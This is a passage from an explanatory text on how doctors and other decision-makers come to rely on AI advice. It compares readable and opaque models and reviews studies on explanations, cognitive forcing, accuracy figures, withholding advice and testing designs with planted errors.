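Rudin's position is strongest when the data are a table of meaningful facts, as in credit, bail and many hospital risk scores, because a readable model often gives up little or no accuracy there. The case is stronger still when past decisions have distorted the outcomes, as intensive care did for asthma patients, because a model that has learned the distortion can still score well on old records. A readable model also helps when a person has the right to contest the result. A trial may show that a bail score works well on average, but that doesn't help Mr Doyle prove that somebody else's arrest is on his record.

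The case for relying on testing is strongest for images and other raw signals, where nobody has a short list of inputs from which to calculate a score. Cancer screening is particularly well suited to testing because there are many similar cases, missed cancers usually come to light within a few years, and the radiologist can examine the image herself. If an opaque program finds more cancers in a randomised trial without causing more false alarms, rejecting it because nobody can read it would leave some of those cancers undetected.

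Many systems fall between these two groups, such as a sepsis alarm that combines laboratory results with a continuous heart trace. For these, the weaker of Rudin's two policy proposals is useful. It would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, so a buyer could see how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well.

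Suppose that 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients will get much worse. An opaque model identifies 620 of them, and a readable model that raises the same number of alarms identifies 600. The hospital would have to decide whether identifying 20 more patients is worth the risk of faults that nobody can find by reading the model. It probably would be if the opaque model had passed a trial in similar hospitals, with results for separate groups of patients. If the model had been tested only on the developer's old records, the hospital would have no good reason to expect it to identify the 20 additional patients.

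A readable model would also need testing on local patients, because reading it can reveal an absurd weight but not how many of the people it flags will fall ill. Robodebt's formula fitted on one line and Epic's first sepsis model was an ordinary regression, yet both made serious errors.

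## Which designs make advice easier to check?

A doctor using a well-tested system still has to decide whether to check each piece of advice. Checking takes effort and usually only confirms that the advice was right. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept wrong advice often choose to do so, though not always consciously, by weighing the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer.

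The expected benefit of checking advice is roughly the chance that the advice is wrong, multiplied by the chance that a check would reveal the error and by the harm the error would do. Suppose 10% of the advice is wrong, a check finds 80% of the errors, and each error causes an hour of extra work. Checking then saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so a one-minute check is worthwhile and a ten-minute check isn't. If the system improves until only 1% of its advice is wrong, checking saves about half a minute, and even the one-minute check is no longer worthwhile. In medicine, the doctor does the checking but the patient suffers most of the harm from errors, so the doctor may skip checks that the patient would want.

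### Mazes, drug labels and lists of weights

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 or 25 squares a side, the drawn path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In mazes of 50 squares a side, people accepted fewer wrong answers with the path, because following a line was much easier than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, and people accepted more wrong answers with them than with the drawn path. In a small exploratory group of 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong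 answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers raised the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents.

These mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong path broke a rule that all the participants knew, at a place they could see. Medical advice can be wrong even when all the reasons given for it are true.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations improve decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer. Suppose a system advises a doctor to halve the dose of a drug. One version quotes the drug's label, "halve the dose if kidney clearance is below 30", next to the patient's result of 24. The doctor can confirm the advice in seconds. Another version lists the weight given to each input: kidney clearance 0.41, age 0.22, body weight 0.08. Even if these weights describe the model perfectly,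 she still has to look up the dose herself.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In the five where it did, people working with the AI always did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw just its answer and confidence. The difference is large, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already known.

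Users can verify some answers only in part. A legal path proves that a maze has a way out, but finding that a proposed path is illegal doesn't prove that there is no way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit won't help, but showing paths to all three would. Similarly, when a doctor is choosing between two drugs, a good argument for one doesn't establish that it is better than the other. No explanation lets a judge verify that a defendant will offend again.

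### Evidence one click away

People may check a quoted source if it is easy to do so. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 online workers in *Show me the evidence*, which is reprinted as a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. Each participant saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model had judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They could open two documents the model had based its verdict on without leaving the page.

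The researchers showed one group the reasons for the model's verdict, another group the reasons its certainty was high or low, and a third group only the verdict and the certainty.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

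The gap between right and wrong verdicts was 37 to 39 points in every group, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on it. In Wuhan, written reasons had pushed medical students towards wrong advice. The documents may have prevented that here, but the experiment couldn't test this because every group had them. People who received written reasons were less likely to open all the documents, which suggests they used the reasons partly as a substitute for the evidence.

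Overall, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Warren and colleagues report that in earlier studies, where the sources were links to outside pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them. Putting the evidence on the same screen seems to be an easy improvement, although the tasks also differed. These participants had up to five minutes per claim and could choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas a doctor who rejects advice has to find another answer. Some participants also found documents with statistics more credible, without knowing who had written them.

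Software that gives answers faster doesn't necessarily make them quicker to check. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers either a dashboard of charts or a chatbot that answered questions about the same factory data. The chatbot reduced mental workload and saved time on the easier tasks, but both advantages shrank as the tasks became more complex. Neither tool was consistently more accurate. Figliè and colleagues recommend combining a chatbot with charts and evidence that users can inspect.

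### Answering before seeing the advice

A designer can make checks harder to skip rather than easier to do. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. For example, a doctor might have to enter her own diagnosis before seeing the system's, or wait for the system's explanation.

*To Trust or to Think*, by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), reports the best-known experiment. It tested cognitive forcing, a design approach that prompts people to think about a system's advice before accepting it. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, this made people follow wrong advice less often, but it also made them follow right advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a hospital that picks a design by asking staff which they prefer may pick the wrong one.

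Forcing can improve people's judgement of advice and still increase their mistakes. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice that is right 90% of the time. With forcing, doctors accept 80% of the right advice instead of 85%, and 30% of the wrong advice instead of 50%. They are better at telling right advice from wrong. But in 100 cases they reject 4.5 more right recommendations and only two more wrong ones, so they make 2.5 more mistakes. Forcing is then worthwhile only if following wrong advice does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

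Having doctors answer before they see the AI's output also takes time. Thirty seconds for each of 60 patients is half an hour a day, which is easier to justify for a cancer diagnosis than for a routine reminder. The evidence on order alone is also mixed. In the skin experiments, people deferred to the AI more when they saw its output first, but their accuracy did not change significantly. But the software records the doctor's first answer, which a hospital needs to measure reliance in ordinary use.

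### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a more radical change. In what he calls evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one, and the user decides.

For Ms Rowe's painful calf, the screen would list the swelling and the eleven-hour flight as evidence for a clot, and the game of tennis as evidence for a strain. It would also show that a strain explains the three centimetres of swelling less well. Her doctor would have no verdict to defer to, and would see facts that a one-sided argument for rest could leave out.

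Evaluative AI gives the doctor more to read and withholds an answer that may be accurate. If the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 75% of the time, hiding its conclusion could harm patients more than automation bias would. The system also still chooses the evidence. Warren and colleagues warn that evidence that is selected or taken out of context can be highly persuasive, and that readers may not notice this in long or complex documents. They add that few studies have tested the role of evidence with users, so the case for evaluative AI rests mostly on argument.

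### How reliable is the system on cases like this one?

When a user can't verify an answer, she has to go by how often the system is right. If nobody tells her how often that is, she will form her own impression. Lu and Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people's reliance in this situation depends on how often the model agrees with them in cases where they feel confident. They could therefore come to trust a model because it agrees with them on easy cases, and then follow its wrong advice on hard ones.

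Suppliers usually state a system's overall accuracy. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study of 272 participants that compared five ways of communicating an AI's performance. Stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but information about the AI's performance on similar past cases did. The article draws lessons for physicians, but the participants were not physicians. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying experiment, in which American adults recruited online read short profiles of people in California and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000.

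After ten practice cases, the participants judged 40 more for a bonus and learned after each one whether they had been right. The AI was right about 32 of the 40. The scores below are the researchers' averages, converted to cases out of 40.

| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 |
| The AI's answer | 31.6 |
| The answer and the AI's overall accuracy (80%) | 31.8 |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 33.0 |
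| The answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 32.6 |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. Participants who learned the AI's overall accuracy followed it more often than those who saw only its answer, but they were no better at choosing when to follow it. Their odds of following it were about a third higher whether it was right or wrong, although the estimate for wrong answers was uncertain.

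In the experiment, showing a confidence figure worked at least as well as showing accuracy for similar people. The gains were small. Participants who saw the accuracy for similar people got one more case right, on average, than those who saw the answer alone.

Gurney and colleagues say that this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The 2025 results support this only weakly. The researchers deliberately included four wrong answers for which both the confidence and the accuracy for similar people were misleadingly high. Participants who saw either figure followed these answers more often than those who saw no figure. Those who saw accuracy for similar people followed them slightly less often than those who saw confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the figures were low, as they should be for a wrong answer, both groups followed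 the AI less.

The four groups with AI did not differ in how well they said they understood it. Gurney and colleagues conclude that people learn when to trust a system through exposure rather than explanation. But all the groups had the same practice and feedback, so the study couldn't test the effect of exposure. The experiment does show that people can make better decisions without feeling that they understand the system better.

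A system could also show the similar cases themselves. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts judged tables of data or short texts. Similar examples were the only kind of explanation that improved overall performance, while marking the important inputs did not. Similar images did not protect lay people in the skin experiment, but the system had picked images with the diagnosis it predicted. Cases chosen only for their similarity can have a different outcome from the one predicted, which would warn the user.

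Showing a confidence figure may also be safer than showing an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw the AI's predicted probability while solving puzzles agreed with 75.8% of its right answers and recovered from 37.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, they agreed with 84.2% and recovered from 16.2%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays. In Wuhan, students still followed wrong advice when they saw a probability together with written reasons.

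### A 90% system that is 60% accurate here

Suppose a system is 90% accurate overall but only 60% accurate on cases like the one in front of Dr Reid. Without the system, she is right 75% of the time. The question has two possible answers, the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, and she has no other information.

If she knows only the system's overall accuracy, she should follow its advice, because 90% is better than her own 75%. But the system is right in only 60% of similar cases, so if she knows that figure, she should rely on her own judgement. In 100 such cases, she would then make 75 correct decisions instead of 60.

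The benefit over all her cases is much smaller. If one case in ten is of this kind, the system must be about 93.3% accurate on the rest to average 90%. If she decided the cases of this kind herself and followed the system on the rest, she would be right 0.9 × 93.3% + 0.1 × 75% = 91.5% of the time. That is better than her own 75%, but only 1.5 points better than the system's 90%. Small gains like those Behzad and colleagues found are therefore to be expected, even from people who use the figures perfectly.

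Dr Reid can make the right choice in one of these cases and still turn out to be wrong. Fok and Weld object to grading reliance only by outcomes. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one repays, the same advice turns out right for one and wrong for the other, though nobody could have predicted which. Fok and Weld would grade the user on whether she relied on whichever was more likely to be right, her own judgment or the system's advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the same rule, which picks the human or the AI depending on which has the higher expected score.

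The rule needs two reliable figures. Her 75% should also come from cases like this one, and doctors rarely have such a record. If she guesses, she may guess too high, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) warns that an illusion of competence can hinder appropriate reliance. The system's 60% is equally doubtful if it comes from few cases. Six right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 26% to 88%, while 60 out of 100 narrow the range to about 50% to 70%. A supplier should therefore state how many cases a local figure is based on. The supplier should also calculate that figure from cases the model did not train on. The income model of Behzad and colleagues, for example, was 90% accurate on its training data but 80% accurate on new data.

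The system's answer is still useful when Dr Reid decides for herself. If her errors are unrelated to the system's, she is right about 82% of the time when she and the system agree and 67% when they disagree, so disagreement is a good reason to ask a colleague.

### Withholding the advice

If a system does worse than its users on some kind of case, its developer can have it give no advice on those cases. The software compares each new case with the validation data and withholds its output if, for example, the patient is 15 and everyone in the data was an adult. Fok and Weld compare this division of labour to photography, where a camera's automatic exposure usually works but experienced photographers override it in snow.

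Withholding advice saves the user the effort of checking something nobody has validated, and it keeps wrong answers from influencing her. But it is hard to identify which advice to withhold. Behzad and colleagues trained a second model to predict where their income model would fail, and the best version was right 66% of the time. Suppose a detector that correctly identifies 66% of wrong answers and 66% of right ones screens 1,000 recommendations, 200 of which are wrong. It withholds 132 wrong recommendations and 272 right ones. The accuracy of the remaining advice rises from 80% to about 89%, but users have to decide 404 cases alone. If they get 75% of those right, total correct decisions rise from 800 to 831.

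A detector of unusual cases also misses faults in cases that look ordinary. An X-ray model that relies on a hospital's printed label would give confident scores for X-rays from that hospital, because they resemble its training data. The advice may also still be useful for some unusual patients, which is why the Dutch clinicians and AI experts disagreed about blocking predictions.

Users also have to notice when the system withholds advice. If a sepsis alarm stays silent for patients it can't assess, nurses will read the silence as low risk. The screen should show "no score: blood count missing". Evidence from users is scarce. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares its participants' results with those of a policy of automating only selected cases, but the researchers calculated the policy's results from the data without testing it on users.

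### Testing a design with planted errors

Nobody can predict from a description whether one of these designs will work. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the design tested improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no clear effect. A hospital or agency therefore has to test a design with its own staff before buying it.

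The test needs cases with known answers, including some where the tester has planted wrong advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues made six of their 30 recommendations wrong, which is a reasonable model. Staff answer each case first, then see the advice and give a final answer. Half of them use the new design and half use the plain recommendation. The tester compares how often each group switches to right advice, how often it rejects wrong advice, its final accuracy and its time per case. If only the new design normally asks for a first answer, asking everyone for one would hide part of its effect, so the tester should also run some cases exactly as staff would see them at work.

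The planted errors should resemble the system's real ones. The best source is the mistakes it made in validation, along with the explanations it gave for them. If the tester invents absurd errors, staff will catch them and the design will look better than it is. Some errors should be omissions, such as a bleed that the system fails to mark on a scan.

A small test can detect only large differences between designs. Suppose 40 doctors judge 30 cases each, and each doctor gets wrong advice in six of them. If the doctors' first answer is right in 75% of the cases with wrong advice, there are 180 chances to measure whether they keep that answer, or 90 for each design. If they keep it about 70% of the time, the difference between the designs will have a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many doctors or cases.

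The buyer should decide in advance what result would be good enough and set a limit on the time added. For example, it might accept an extra 20 seconds per case if the share of planted errors that staff caught rose by at least 15 percentage points and the share of correct advice they rejected rose by no more than two points.

Even a good test result is likely to overstate how well staff will catch wrong advice in practice. Staff in a test know they are being watched, and one recommendation in five is wrong. On a ward it may be one in 50, so each check is less likely to find an error and staff will probably check less often. The hospital should repeat the test a few months after the system goes into use, and again after every major update. It can't plant wrong advice in the care of real patients, so it can run these tests by mixing stored cases into short training sessions. Between tests,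 the software can log how often staff open the evidence, how long they spend on it and how often they override the advice. If 60% of them opened the guideline during the trial and 5% open it six months later, the trial's results no longer describe how they use the system.
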